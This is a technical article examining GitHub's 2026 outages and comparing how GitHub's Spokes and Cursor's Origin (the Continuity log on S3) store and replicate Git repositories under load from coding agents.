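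Sidecars ran short of processing power and memory, and errors spread to other systems. A separate bug then gave runners, the machines that run jobs, work that GitHub had cancelled. The runners kept retrying it while the queue of valid jobs grew. GitHub had therefore seen overloaded sidecars and harmful retries combine in another part of its system eleven days before the larger outage. It evidently did not find the same weakness in Central US in time.

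On 26 August a burst of events arrived when a database behind Actions was already close to its limit. Test runs started late or failed to start for almost three hours. GitHub acknowledged that its shared systems had not kept up with the growth of Actions. Engineers had to slow incoming work by hand because there was no automatic safeguard, and the first limit they set on it was too high.

The other two incidents began with suppliers. On 20 August a regional failure in a cloud database delayed status reports from Copilot's cloud agents for nearly ten hours. GitHub identified at least 54 organizations with unusually long delays, but the agents still finished their tasks. On 27 August an outside company that runs the Kimi K3 model had trouble, and at the worst point more than half of Copilot's requests to that model failed.

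Three of the five incidents, including the two that GitHub called significant, were therefore capacity shortages. This makes growth a convincing explanation for much of GitHub's trouble in August, whatever caused the growth.

### Why the incident counts differ

Constantin described the 17 August outage as the seventh incident on GitHub's status page in 15 days, whereas GitHub's monthly report lists only two up to that date. GitHub's reports for other months, including the April report and Oleksy's (2026) *GitHub availability report* for September and October, also cover only some of the incidents on the status page. Pingoru, a monitoring company, counts all of them.

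| Month in 2026 | Incidents in GitHub's report | Incidents counted by Pingoru | Hours with an incident open |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 10 | 27 | 135 |
| August | 5 | 27 | 75 |
| September | 2 | 14 | 46 |
| October | 8 | 25 | 54 |

Pingoru's count includes very small problems, such as one in October that slowed parts of the service and stayed open for eight minutes, and another that affected only two Grok models in Copilot. GitHub seems to leave many such cases out of its monthly reports, though the August report includes the Kimi K3 failure. The five incidents in that report lasted about 33 hours in total, less than half of the 75 hours Pingoru recorded.

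Neither count measures downtime well, because an open incident may affect every user or a few dozen organizations. The number of hours in which users could not push, test or merge would be more useful to someone choosing a code host, but neither source gives it. Still, both counts show a much better September and a worse October. They differ on April and August. GitHub reported twice as many incidents in April as in August, while Pingoru counted 27 in each month, though April's stayed open for many more hours. GitHub's reported total of ten in April was clearly worse than the two to six a month it had reported from October 2025 to March 2026.

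Load does not explain all of these failures. On 23 April a fault in GitHub's merge queue produced incorrect merges that silently undid earlier changes to some projects' main code. GitHub learned of the problem three and a half hours later, and only because customers reported it. For a code host this is arguably worse than an outage, because developers may not notice that a merge has removed a colleague's work.

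According to GitHub's May report, test runners had problems for almost four hours on 5 May. Work to fix them introduced a configuration error that caused another incident the next day.

### Repairs, and the record since August

GitHub's repair programme aims to add capacity, use it more efficiently and remove bottlenecks that many services share. By 20 August GitHub had added more than 3 million processor cores and 120 petabytes of fast storage. It had installed as much hardware as the power supply in its existing data centres allowed, which is one reason for its hurried move to Azure. Tom's Hardware reports that by late October the additions had reached 4 million cores, 160 petabytes of storage and 50 terabits a second of network capacity.

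Moving a service this large while people are using it is delicate. On 11 August GitHub ran one of its main production databases from Azure for the first time, and it moved two more on 27 August. It also moved 24 authentication tables off its oldest shared database, which cut the load on that database's copies by about a million queries a second. This matters because when features share a database, a problem with one can spread to many others.

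Some of the relief was temporary. Processor use in the cache, a store of frequently needed data, had peaked at 98% on an overloaded group of servers. GitHub moved a third of Actions jobs off that group, which lowered processor use to 80% and gained an estimated three months. GitHub called this containment and said it still needed a more durable solution.

GitHub also now measures failures separately for merges, reviews and comments, because many successful views of pull requests could previously hide that nobody was able to merge them. On 21 August it began combining customers' support requests with its own measurements to detect serious incidents automatically.

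September was quieter, with two reported incidents. The latest monthly report, which Oleksy published on 13 November, lists eight for October. On 5 October, a partial network failure at GitHub's cloud provider disrupted connections to databases that the Actions job service needs. Network Incidents' *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained* (2026) describes how the service's calls waited for replies instead of failing at once, so they piled up until the service ran out of memory.

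GitHub moved the jobs to a healthy region, which then also became overloaded. For about 90 minutes, most jobs on GitHub's own runners did not start within five minutes. Customers who supplied their own runners were unaffected. The cause was different from August's, but the overload again spread when GitHub moved work elsewhere. After 17 August, GitHub had promised better safeguards for that situation, among other repairs.

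Later in October, heavy load on the system that passes events between services delayed pull request updates for several hours. On 27 October, the migration itself caused errors. A scheduled cleanup deleted about 59 million records while GitHub was moving tables between databases, and the new database fell up to an hour behind. For about an hour, some apps received "not found" errors when they tried to reach repositories. The errors affected only 1.24% of authenticated Git requests on average, but they show how the migration could reduce reliability before improving it.

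GitHub is also redesigning how it stores code. *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* (Celenza, 2026) explains that the growing number of writes, such as pushes, can strain systems that all repositories depend on. Two weeks later, *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* (White and Dye, 2026) reported that GitHub had copied 99.99999% of its repositories to Azure. The remaining one in ten million can't be copied until GitHub changes Spokes, the system that keeps copies of a repository in sync.

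Agent traffic hit GitHub in the middle of its migration and forced it to rethink its architecture, according to the French trade publication LeMagIT (*Face à la surcharge de l’IA agentique, GitHub accélère la réarchitecture*, 2026). GitHub's stated goal supports that view. On 5 November, *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) presented a design that would let thousands of agents push to a single repository at once. Cursor had simulated much the same workload when it tested Origin before the June announcement.

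## Why is it hard to host Git repositories at scale?

Git reads a project's history through long chains of small lookups, which are fast only when the data is on a local disk. A code host can't keep each repository on just one disk, because a single machine can fail and can serve only a limited number of clones. It needs copies on several machines, and keeping them identical slows down every push. GitHub's solution, a system called Spokes, has worked for more than a decade. But it works poorly for extremely busy repositories and for huge numbers of idle ones, and coding agents are creating more of both.

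### How Git stores a project

Git stores a project's history as pieces of data called objects. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree lists the files and subfolders in one folder, with the hash of each. A commit contains the hash of the tree for the project's top folder and the hash of the previous commit, called its parent.

Git names each object with a hash of its type, size and contents, as *How Git Stores Objects* shows. It then compresses the object and saves it as a file under that name.

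Suppose the online shop's payment test is in a folder called "tests", and the developer changes the test's timeout from five seconds to ten. Git creates a new blob for the edited file. It also creates a new tree for the "tests" folder, because the old one lists the old blob's hash, and a new tree for the top folder, because the old one lists the old "tests" tree's hash. With the commit, that makes four new objects. Every other file and folder keeps its old object, however large the project is.

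Storing both versions of the test in full would waste space, because they differ by a single number. Git therefore gathers objects into a packfile and stores most of them as deltas, or differences from another object in the same packfile. A separate index gives each object's position in the packfile, according to Git's documentation. Git chooses which objects to pair by comparing each one only with its neighbours in a list (GitHub, 2021). Comparing every possible pair would be impractical, because a repository with two million objects has about two trillion of them.

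Git also uses packfiles to send data. A clone downloads a packfile, and a push uploads one that contains the new objects. A host can store code in any form, but it has to produce a packfile whenever someone clones a repository.

### Why distance slows Git down

Suppose the developer wants to know who set the timeout to five seconds. Git starts at the latest commit, which contains the hash of the top folder's tree. That tree contains the hash of the "tests" tree, which lists the hash of the test file. Git then repeats these steps for the parent commit, checks whether the file's hash has changed, and continues back through the history. It can't request the parent in advance because the parent's hash is inside the commit it is still waiting for.

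If the search takes 1,000 lookups and each takes 1 millisecond over a network, the developer waits one second. On a fast local disk, at perhaps 0.1 milliseconds each, the same search takes a tenth of a second. Deltas widen the gap, because if Git has to read five pieces of the packfile to rebuild each object, the search takes five seconds over the network and half a second on the local disk.

Adding servers doesn't help with this, because each of the 1,000 lookups depends on the last. If they were independent, Git could send them all at once and have the answers in little more than a millisecond. The example is realistic. GitHub's *Introducing DGit*, which announced Spokes under its original name, says that a simple command to list past changes can load thousands of objects in sequence.

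### Objects in a key-value store

Every object has a unique name, so it seems natural to put them all in a distributed key-value store, a database spread over many machines that looks up data by key. Shawn Pearce tried this at Google with JGit, a version of Git written in Java.

Pearce's *Update on JGit on DHT* (2011) estimates that the test case, a clone of the Linux kernel, could take 15 to 30 minutes. The kernel repository then had two million objects and about 400 MB of data. In a simulation, storing ordinary packfiles on a slow remote filesystem cut the time to a matter of minutes, even though each 1 MB read took half a second to two seconds.

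Pearce gave figures to explain the difference. Git's index uses 28 bytes per object, but the database used at least 117, mostly for long text keys. Cloning the kernel therefore meant reading 248 MiB of index data (a MiB is about a million bytes) instead of 55 MiB, in addition to the code itself. The database also stored groups of objects under hashes, which are unrelated to the order in which Git reads them, so the server couldn't read ahead as it can with a packfile.

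Origin's engineers draw on this history. In *Git at any scale*, Vicent Martí, a former GitHub engineer now at Cursor, attributes the failure to Git's requirement that servers send packfiles. Pearce also blamed poor choices in the database's layout, so the experiment is stronger evidence against that design than against the whole idea. Martí calls the placement of objects in packfiles random, whereas Pearce found that related objects were usually close together, at least in packfiles written by JGit.

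Pearce deleted the key-value code on 5 September 2012. Its replacement, which kept whole packfiles in remote storage, had already been running at Google for many months (Pearce, 2012, *Delete storage.dht package*). Remote storage could therefore work for Git as long as the packfiles stayed intact. Cursor's storage system, Continuity, also keeps packfiles in remote storage.

### Shared and replicated filesystems

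GitHub tried to distribute the filesystem underneath Git without changing Git itself. According to Martí, the first version of GitHub ran on one powerful machine that held both the website and the repositories. Adding web servers was easy, but they all needed access to the same repositories.

The obvious solution was NFS, which lets a computer use a folder on another machine as though it were local. NFS was slow for the reason illustrated by the 1,000 lookups. It was also buggy because Git relies on details of how a local disk locks and reads files, which work differently over a network.

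GitHub then tried two systems, GFS and DRBD, that copy a disk's raw blocks without regard to the files they belong to. GFS didn't last long, but GitHub used DRBD until Spokes replaced it. GitHub arranged its file servers in pairs, joined by a cable, and DRBD copied everything from the active server to a spare. When the active server failed, a person had to confirm the fault and order the spare to take over. If both failed, hundreds of thousands of repositories could go offline.

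Martí blames Git's scattered reads for the trouble with all of these systems. This explains NFS well but is less convincing for DRBD, because the active server in each pair had its own disks. GitHub's account focuses on the manual switch to the spare servers, which sat mostly idle. GitHub's *Stretching Spokes* adds that DRBD was so sensitive to delay that both copies had to be right next to each other, where one fire or power cut could affect both.

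Microsoft used a filesystem for the Windows source code that makes enormous clones manageable by downloading files to a developer's computer only when needed. In a discussion of Martí's post on Hacker News (2026), a commenter cites it to argue that Martí dismisses filesystems too quickly, but it doesn't determine how the server should store its copies.

### How Spokes handles a push

GitHub began developing Spokes around 2013, by Martí's account, and other code hosts have since adopted similar designs. Spokes keeps at least three replicas of each repository, on servers in different racks. Each replica is an ordinary Git repository on a fast local disk, so the long chains of lookups never cross the network. Spokes copies changes between replicas at the Git level instead of the disk-block level.

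A push consists of a packfile, which contains the new objects and may be large, and a tiny reference update, which moves a branch name to the new commit. Nobody can find a commit until a reference leads to it, so Spokes can send the packfile to all the replicas at once and let them finish in any order. It has to time only the reference update carefully.

For that, Spokes uses a standard method called three-phase commit. One program acts as coordinator. Say the developer pushes the ten-second timeout to the branch "increase-test-timeout":

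1. **Voting.** The coordinator asks every replica whether it can move the branch from the old commit to the new one. Each replica locks the branch and checks that it still points to the old commit. If a colleague has pushed to the branch in the meantime, the check fails and the developer has to fetch the colleague's work first.
2. **Pre-commit.** If the vote succeeds, the coordinator tells the replicas so, and they acknowledge it. The branch has not moved yet.
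3. **Commit.** The coordinator tells the replicas to go ahead. They move the branch and release their locks.

The middle phase protects against a coordinator crash. Without it, a replica that voted yes and then received no further messages could not determine whether the others had also voted yes, so it would have to keep the branch locked. The pre-commit message gives the replicas the result of the vote, so they can finish the update without the original coordinator.

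Once the push succeeds, Spokes can send a clone to any healthy replica. With three replicas, a repository can handle nearly three times as many reads, which is a good tradeoff because GitHub estimated about 100 reads for every write. Keeping the replicas identical also avoids confusing failures. If the shop ran its tests on 100 machines and three of them cloned from an outdated replica, those three would not find the commit they were supposed to test.

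### How many replicas have to agree

Martí writes that Spokes accepts a push when a majority of replicas acknowledge it, but the interactive simulator in the same post waits for all five.

GitHub's *Building resilience in Spokes* describes how Spokes sends each write to every replica but needs only a strict majority, and at least two, to accept it. That means two replicas out of three, or three out of four or five.

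The replicas nearly always all agree. When GitHub wrote the post, it was accepting many millions of writes a day, and only a few dozen had a split vote. Usually one replica was busy and its connection timed out, so the others went ahead without it. Spokes then stopped using that replica until an automatic repair brought it up to date, typically within a minute or two. The simulator therefore shows a normal push, while Martí's majority is the minimum needed when something goes wrong. According to *Building Reliability with Spokes*, a talk by GitHub engineer Reynolds, if only one healthy replica remains, people can still read the repository but can't push to it.

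The majority rule also puts simultaneous pushes in order. Each write has to lock a majority of the replicas, and only one write can hold a majority at a time. So Spokes, as GitHub described it, handles a repository's writes one after another, even when they update different branches.

### Why pushes have to queue

Much of the criticism of Spokes comes from Martí, who has inside knowledge of it but also works on a competing product. GitHub's detailed posts are old, from when it hosted between 35 million and 70 million repositories. By 2021 it had more than 200 million. The arithmetic below follows from the published design, but today's system may differ in places.

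If a message takes 20 milliseconds to travel between the coordinator and a replica, a round trip takes 40 milliseconds and the three phases take at least 120. A repository that handles one update at a time can then complete at most about eight updates a second, however powerful its servers are.

GitHub's figures were worse, because it wanted replicas on both sides of the United States. A round trip across the country took 60 to 80 milliseconds, and Spokes needed a fourth round trip to lock the replicas. Each update therefore took about a third of a second, which allowed about three updates a second. If the shop's twenty agents all pushed at once, the last would wait about seven seconds, which is tolerable, but with a thousand agents the last would wait more than five minutes.

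GitHub's own record-keeping made the queue longer. When someone updated the main branch, GitHub test-merged every open pull request and saved the results as references. One push could trigger more than a hundred of these reference updates and keep the repository busy for about 30 seconds. GitHub responded by combining many of the updates and processing users' pushes first.

Another delay came from checking that the replicas matched. Spokes computes a checksum, a short number that summarizes all of a replica's references. Reading every reference after each push would be slow in a large repository, so Spokes updates the previous checksum instead:

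new checksum = old checksum XOR hash(name, old value) XOR hash(name, new value)

XOR is an operation on bits that cancels itself out when applied twice with the same value. The first hash removes the branch's old position from the checksum and the second adds the new one, so the amount of work doesn't depend on how many other branches there are.

After a repair, however, Spokes had to compute the checksum from scratch. By 2021 it did this while holding a lock on five replicas in three data centres, which stopped anyone else from pushing to some very large repositories for 20 to 30 seconds. GitHub cut the wait to less than a second by computing the checksum before taking the lock.

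### Too few replicas for some, too many for others

Many large companies keep most of their code in one huge repository, called a monorepo. Every CI run reads from it, and three replicas may not be enough to serve all the runs. Adding replicas lets a host serve more clones, but it slows down pushes, because each phase of a push normally lasts until the slowest replica responds.

If each replica is slow 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n replicas is slow during a phase is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

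| Replicas | Chance of a delay in one phase | Chance of a delay in at least one of three phases |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 9% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |

In principle, Spokes could continue once a majority of replicas had answered, without waiting for the slow ones. But it would then have to take the slow replicas out of use and repair them. With 50 replicas, a large share of pushes would leave at least one needing repair.

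Small repositories are also hard to host at scale, because even those that are rarely used need several copies. Martí says agents often create large numbers of throwaway repositories that hardly anyone opens again. A million of them need three million copies under Spokes, or five million at the default GitHub had adopted by 2021. The host can't safely keep only one copy of each, because its servers hold the only authoritative record, and the code would be lost if the disk holding that copy failed.

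Spokes also depends on a database that records which servers hold each repository, along with the checksums. The system has to detect a damaged copy quickly and repair it. If two of a repository's three copies are damaged at once, nobody can push.

### Tidying up between pushes

Each push leaves another packfile on the server, with its own index. To find one object in a repository with 100 packfiles, Git might have to search 100 indexes. Newer versions of Git can combine the indexes, but the server still has to merge the packfiles eventually, which takes a lot of processing power. Under Spokes, every replica has to merge its own packfiles. Martí warns that if two replicas of the same repository start merging at the same time, the repository can easily fail over, meaning its traffic has to move to other servers.

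In 2021 GitHub ran this maintenance after every 50 pushes, or sooner if enough new data had arrived. The shop's twenty agents, pushing three times each, would trigger it in one morning. That is harmless for a small project, but in a busy monorepo maintenance could take minutes while people kept pushing, and it sometimes failed to finish. GitHub then waited seven days before trying again, and pushes slowed in the meantime.

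GitHub fixed most of these failures by limiting how many compute-intensive comparisons Git makes when it looks for deltas. It also began retrying every four hours, up to three times, hoping to reach a quiet part of the customer's day, but agents that work through the night will leave fewer quiet periods.

### What GitHub is changing

After the 2021 repairs, GitHub said it had "years of headroom" for even the largest monorepos, and that headroom lasted about five years. In an April update on its reliability, GitHub (2026) called the rise of large monorepos "a much harder scaling challenge" than the growing number of repositories. In August, GitHub said its next milestone was a design in which read capacity grows in proportion to the number of readers, starting with the largest monorepos. GitHub's engineers therefore agree with at least part of Martí's diagnosis.

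Better storage would not necessarily have kept GitHub online. Some commenters on Hacker News argue that GitHub's trouble comes from pull requests and Actions and has little to do with Git, and the causes of its August outages mostly support them. Others point to the April statement about monorepos. Storage seems to limit how far the busiest repositories can grow, but most of the recent downtime had other causes.

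The move to Azure shows that limit. The few repositories GitHub could not copy there are among the most heavily used on the platform. ServerNews' *GitHub перевела 99,99999 % репозиториев в облако Azure* (2026) quotes GitHub as saying that the only obstacle is a round trip of 25 milliseconds. If each update takes four round trips, as in GitHub's older description, it would need at least 100 milliseconds. A repository could then accept at most ten updates a second, which is presumably too few for the busiest ones.

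GitHub's planned fix is what White and Dye call "per-reference quorums". Judging by the name, replicas would vote on each branch separately, so agents pushing to different branches would no longer wait for one another. Changes to the same branch, including merges into main, would still have to queue.

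## How does Origin store code?

Origin keeps the authoritative copy of each repository in object storage, cloud storage that durably keeps whole files under names. Origin's servers hold working copies on fast local disks, and no code is lost if a server loses its copy. Under Spokes, the replicas are the only authoritative record, so they have to vote on every push. Cursor's storage system, Continuity, replaces that vote with one small write to S3, Amazon's object storage service.

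Continuity stores each repository in S3 as a write-ahead log, an ordered record of changes that a server can use to rebuild the current state. Databases have long used such logs to recover from crashes. Most of what Cursor has published about Continuity is in one engineering post by Martí, who says Cursor runs the system directly on S3 but designed it to work on any cloud with compatible storage.

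### One push, step by step

Suppose the log for the online shop's repository has 41 entries when the developer pushes the ten-second timeout to "increase-test-timeout".

1. The server writes the pushed packfile to its local disk and uploads it to S3 at the same time. The upload becomes entry 42, but nobody can see the new commit yet.
2. Git prepares the reference update on the server's local copy of the repository. It locks the branch and checks that nobody else has moved it.
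3. The server adds a pointer to entry 42 to the log's index, a separate small file in S3 that lists the entries in order. This publishes the push.
4. The server tells the developer that the push succeeded.

The order matters if the server crashes. If it crashes after step 1, S3 holds an entry that the index doesn't list, which wastes a little space but does no harm. The developer sees an error and pushes again. If it crashes after step 3, the push has gone through even if the developer never receives the confirmation. Another server can rebuild the branch from the log, and if the developer pushes again, there will be nothing left to send.

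Origin saves work compared with Spokes mainly because only one server has to prepare the reference update, instead of a majority of the replicas. The data still needs several copies, which Amazon now keeps inside S3. A commenter on Hacker News cites Amazon's durability figure of 99.999999999%. If that is the chance of a file surviving a year, a customer with ten million files would lose one every 10,000 years on average.

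The index can stay small because each packfile has its own index of the objects inside it. The programmer dangoodmanUT makes this point in *Show HN* when discussing WalTier, a version of Cursor's log for other kinds of data. WalTier needs extra machinery because its logs can grow to gigabytes, while Git's can stay in the megabytes.

### Two pushes at once

Continuity normally sends all of a repository's pushes to one server, called the primary. But during a network fault or software update, two servers may briefly accept pushes for the same repository. Continuity handles this with compare-and-swap, which replaces a file only if it hasn't changed since the writer last read it.

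Suppose servers A and B have both read version 7 of the shop's index. The developer's push reaches A just as an agent's push, with the gift card button, reaches B. Both servers upload their packfiles. The diagrams in Martí's post show competing entries with the same number but different suffixes, so neither upload overwrites the other.

Server A then sends S3 a request to replace version 7 of the index with one that includes the developer's push. S3 accepts it, and the index is now at version 8. A moment later, server B also tries to replace version 7, and S3 rejects the request because that version is no longer current. B has to download version 8, add the developer's push to its local copy and check whether the agent's push can still be applied.

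If the agent pushed to a different branch, B tries again with version 8. If the agent and the developer pushed to the same branch, B rejects the agent's push, and the agent has to fetch the developer's commit before trying again. With an ordinary write, B would have overwritten A's index, and the developer's commit would have disappeared from the shared history after A had reported success.

Martí mentions retries only briefly. *Scaling Git* (pks-gitlab, 2026), a similar proposal from GitLab, describes them in more detail. The losing server compares three sets of references: the set it started from, its own new set and the winner's. If no branch changed in both new sets, the server combines them and retries. Otherwise it rejects the push. The server can keep all the objects without comparing them, because their names come from their contents.

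### Sharing index updates

Writing to S3 takes longer than writing to a local disk. If each index update took 50 milliseconds and covered one push, a repository could accept only 20 pushes a second. If ten pushes shared each update, the repository could accept 200 a second, although some would wait a few milliseconds for the next batch.

Martí says Cursor uses "carefully tuned" batching to avoid a separate S3 write for every push. Since each push's data still goes into its own file, several pushes presumably share an index update.

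Batching speeds up the queue but doesn't remove it, because every push to a repository, on any branch, must still be ordered in a single log.

### Choosing a server

Spokes needs a database that records which servers hold each repository. Continuity instead uses rendezvous hashing to calculate where a repository should be. It combines the repository's name with each server's name and runs the result through a hash function, which always produces the same random-looking number for the same input. The server with the highest number becomes the primary.

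Here is an example with three repositories and three servers:

| Repository | Server A | Server B | Server C | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shop | 71 | 23 | 94 | C, A, B |
| blog | 88 | 64 | 12 | A, B, C |
| payroll | 35 | 90 | 52 | B, C, A |

Server C is the primary for the shop repository. If the shop repository needs two copies, the second goes on server A. If C fails, A becomes the shop repository's primary, while the blog and payroll repositories keep their existing primaries. Anyone with a repository's name and the list of healthy servers can work out these assignments without looking anything up.

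If one of three servers failed, rendezvous hashing would assign a new primary only to the third of repositories that had lost theirs. A simpler scheme would number the repositories, divide each number by the number of servers and use the remainder to choose a server. After the same failure, it would have to move about two-thirds of all repositories, including half of those on servers that were still working.

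The calculation can pick the wrong server if the list of healthy servers is out of date. If C is slow and only part of the system has marked it as failed, some pushes may go to C and others to A. Compare-and-swap keeps the log correct, so the disagreement only causes a few retries. A companion page to GitLab's *Scaling Git* describes a design with the same tradeoff. GitLab's servers would exchange information about failures without a central coordinator, which cannot guarantee a single writer per repository.

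### Rebuilding a lost copy

If A takes over the shop's repository without having a copy, it reads the index from S3, downloads the packfiles and applies the reference updates in order. A repair team doesn't have to find a healthy replica first. The result is an ordinary Git repository on a local disk, as under Spokes.

Martí says Continuity can rebuild copies very efficiently but doesn't give times. The shop's repository might take a second or two. A 20 GB monorepo would take at least 16 seconds over a 10 Gbps connection and at least 160 seconds over a 1 Gbps connection. Developers would notice that delay if no other server had a copy. GitLab's proposal lists slow first downloads of large repositories among its main risks and suggests loading copies before anyone requests them.

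### From one replica to hundreds

Continuity can give each repository as many replicas as its traffic requires. A throwaway repository created by an agent needs only one, because S3 holds the authoritative copy. If nobody uses the repository for a while, the server deletes that replica and rebuilds it when someone next fetches the code. A million idle repositories would need at least three million copies under Spokes, but might have none on Origin's servers.

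A busy monorepo has the opposite problem. According to pks-gitlab, one clone of GitLab's main repository uses 4–6 GB of server memory, so a server with 64 GB could handle only 10 to 16 such clones at once, however fast its processor. Adding replicas raises the limit, and in Continuity it shouldn't slow down pushes, because the primary doesn't wait for the other replicas, which catch up from S3 on their own.

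Continuity's replicas also do less maintenance. Under Spokes, every replica merges its own packfiles. In Continuity, only the primary does this merging, called compaction. It uploads the merged packfiles to S3, and the other replicas download them.

This saves processing power but uses more bandwidth. If the primary produces a new 2 GB packfile, 100 replicas have to download 200 GB between them. To limit this traffic, GitLab proposes that its servers keep packfiles in a series where each is at least r times the size of the next, and stop merging any packfile that reaches a threshold T. The packfiles that can still be merged would then total at most T × r / (r − 1), however large the repository grows. With a threshold of 1 GB and a ratio of 2, that limit is 2 GB.

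### How reads stay up to date

After each push, the primary sends the other servers short messages with the details they need to fetch the new entry from S3. It sends them over UDP, a network protocol that doesn't guarantee delivery.

Continuity therefore doesn't rely on them for correctness. Before a replica serves a clone or fetch, it checks with S3 whether the log's index has changed since it last read it. If it hasn't, S3 sends a short reply, which takes less than 10 milliseconds on average, and the replica serves the request immediately. If it has, S3 sends the new index, and the replica catches up before serving the request.

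Suppose the shop's CI system starts 100 test runs right after the developer's push, and one replica has missed the message. Before serving any code, that replica checks S3, finds entry 42, and downloads it, so all 100 runs get the commit they are supposed to test.

Ten milliseconds hardly matters for a clone that takes several seconds. It matters more for small requests, such as finding which commit the main branch points to, because the check may take longer than the lookup. pks-gitlab suggests caching the answer for a short time, but a server could return old data during that time.

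### How fast is it?

Cursor has published two sets of performance figures. Noqta's *Cursor Origin* (2026) lists the first, from a demonstration at Cursor's June conference. The second is in Martí's August post.

| Claim | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 22.6 commits a second in one repository | June | Conference demonstration |
| 296,000 clones an hour, or about 82 a second | June | Conference demonstration |
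| Up to 120 pushes a second | August | S3 Standard, with compaction and replication running |
| More than 300 pushes a second | August | S3 Express One Zone, a faster type of S3 storage |
| Read capacity grows in proportion to the number of replicas | August | Synthetic tests with up to 100 replicas |

Noqta also reports 81,360 pushes an hour, which is exactly 22.6 a second, so each push in the demonstration probably contained one commit. The August figures are five to thirteen times higher, but the system didn't necessarily become faster over the summer, because Cursor may not have been trying to reach its limit in June.

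A chart with the August figures is labelled as showing Cursor's own monorepo, "everysphere". At 120 pushes a second, simultaneous pushes from a thousand agents would finish in about eight seconds, compared with more than five minutes under Spokes as GitHub once described it. This is a large improvement if the figures are right, though GitHub has changed Spokes since that description.

S3 Express One Zone, which produced the faster result, keeps data in a single Amazon availability zone (one or more data centres in the same area), so a disaster there could destroy the log itself. S3 Standard spreads data over several zones. Martí doesn't say which type of storage holds customers' repositories.

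The post also gives two accounts of what limits pushes. It first says the system can accept them "as fast as our disk allows". The performance section says pushes are limited on S3 Standard by how quickly Continuity can update the log, and on S3 Express by how quickly Git can compact the repository. The measurements fit the second account, because changing the type of S3 storage more than doubled the push rate. Martí also writes of hundreds of replicas, but the tests stopped at 100.

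Martí leaves out several details that would help a customer, including the size of the pushes, the number of servers, the length of the tests and how long an individual push takes. For a team that pushes a few times an hour, the time per push matters much more than throughput, and Continuity has to finish two S3 writes, one after the other, before it can confirm a push.

The June demonstration included automatic failover in less than 10 milliseconds. This is plausible if the next server already has a current copy, but not if it has to rebuild a large one. Cursor also claimed that changes reached its servers worldwide in under 400 milliseconds.

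Cursor made all of these measurements itself, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a comparable test of Origin. Cursor also hasn't shown how the system performs under a load close to GitHub's. GitHub's 2.9 billion commits in August averaged about 1,100 a second across hundreds of millions of repositories, and it handles far more reads than commits. Continuity spreads repositories over many servers and has no shared location database, so its total capacity could in principle grow well beyond that of any one repository. But a beta for paying customers is unlikely to have tested this.

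GitHub's figures are also hard to compare. In August it published two charts of fetches per second, one levelling off at about 1,000 and the other climbing to about 1,800, but it didn't say how many servers or repositories they covered.

### Dependence on S3

Continuity is simple largely because S3 handles much of the difficult work. Critics on Hacker News object that Cursor has moved the hard problem to another layer without explaining how that layer works. One points out that S3 is "a proprietary product, not an algorithm".

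The objection is a fair criticism of the explanation but a weaker argument against the design. Most companies would struggle to build storage as durable as S3, and using S3 lets Cursor concentrate on less code. Other commenters say S3 only fairly recently gained two features that Continuity needs: the guarantee that a reader sees a completed write immediately, and compare-and-swap. GitHub therefore could not have built the same system on S3 when it began work on Spokes in 2013.

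Origin's dependence on S3's uptime is a more practical concern. Every push must write to S3 and every read must check it, so a regional S3 failure would probably stop both, even if all of Origin's servers were working. Continuity could serve possibly outdated copies during such a failure, but Martí doesn't describe this option. One commenter puts S3's availability at 99.99%, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. That would be a good record for a code host, but Origin's own faults would add to the downtime.

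Moving to another supplier could also be harder than the term "S3-compatible" suggests. Commenters disagree about how many other services support conditional writes, the feature behind compare-and-swap, and those that do may still be slower or less reliable. pks-gitlab lists the features GitLab would need from any storage supplier, including conditional writes, immediate visibility of completed writes and alphabetical file listings. The proposal also warns that request limits could become a bottleneck. Continuity could have the same problem because it contacts S3 for every read.

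### Is Git storage the main problem?

Some of the Hacker News critics doubt that Git storage is what makes GitHub unreliable, and GitHub's April reliability update gives them some support. It lists Git storage as one of twelve systems that a single pull request can involve. GitHub's most urgent repairs that spring concerned webhooks (messages that notify other programs of events), login sessions and the database load from checking users' permissions.

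Origin needs most of the same systems. It has to store comments, check permissions, notify apps and start tests, but Cursor has published much less about how it does these things. Martí's claim that there is no relational database to operate applies to Continuity, and Origin may well use one for its other features. A Hacker News commenter predicts that Cursor will run into similar trouble once it attracts large paying customers, but Origin is too new for anyone to know.

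The log would also have been of limited help with GitHub's worst storage-related incident this year. Martí says Cursor can reconstruct every earlier state of a repository and trace the damage from a bug. But when GitHub's merge queue silently undid changes in April, affecting 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories, Git still had all the commits. A complete log would have shown what happened, but not which changes to keep. GitHub said it couldn't safely repair every repository automatically, presumably because some teams had already built new work on top of the faulty merges.

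Good evidence on the other side comes from GitHub, which has called large monorepos and their read load a major scaling problem. pks-gitlab also reports that sudden waves of CI fetches against one repository often overwhelm GitLab's servers.

The strongest support comes from Datadog, which sells monitoring software and has no competing code host to promote. Datadog keeps its code on GitHub but ran its tests through GitLab's replicated storage. In *20× the CI traffic without getting slower*, Thompson and Esponda describe CI outages that lasted hours and became more frequent as coding agents increased the load. A single fetch from a Datadog monorepo could use several seconds of processing time, and hundreds of jobs often arrived at once.

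Adding servers sometimes made matters worse, because each write had to reach every replica. Martí's criticism of Spokes is similar, and these engineers had the problem themselves. Their experience shows that fetches alone can halt a large company's testing, but it doesn't show that Git storage caused GitHub's August outages.

### Other systems with similar ideas

Datadog's solution, gitretriever, separates reads from writes more completely than Continuity does. GitHub remains the authoritative host and accepts all pushes. A small group of servers called mirrors continually copies changes from GitHub. A larger group called relays copies those changes from the mirrors and serves the CI jobs. The relays reuse the mirrors' packfiles and indexes without processing them again, much as Continuity's replicas reuse the primary's compacted packfiles.

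Gitretriever handles more than 100 million requests a week, or about 165 a second on average, across roughly 5,500 repositories. Traffic grew twentyfold in four months while the median response time stayed at about 40 milliseconds. Because these figures come from production, they are better evidence than Cursor's synthetic tests for using read copies that are easy to create and replace, but they don't cover pushes. The relays don't check with GitHub before each read, so the data they return can be slightly out of date.

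Datadog's gitretriever has another optimization that Martí's post doesn't mention. When many jobs request the same data, it builds the packfile once and reuses it, which covers about half of the fetches that need one. Many programs didn't need a clone, only one file or the latest commit on a branch. Datadog let them request this directly, which takes milliseconds instead of the about 75 seconds needed for even a partial clone of a large monorepo.

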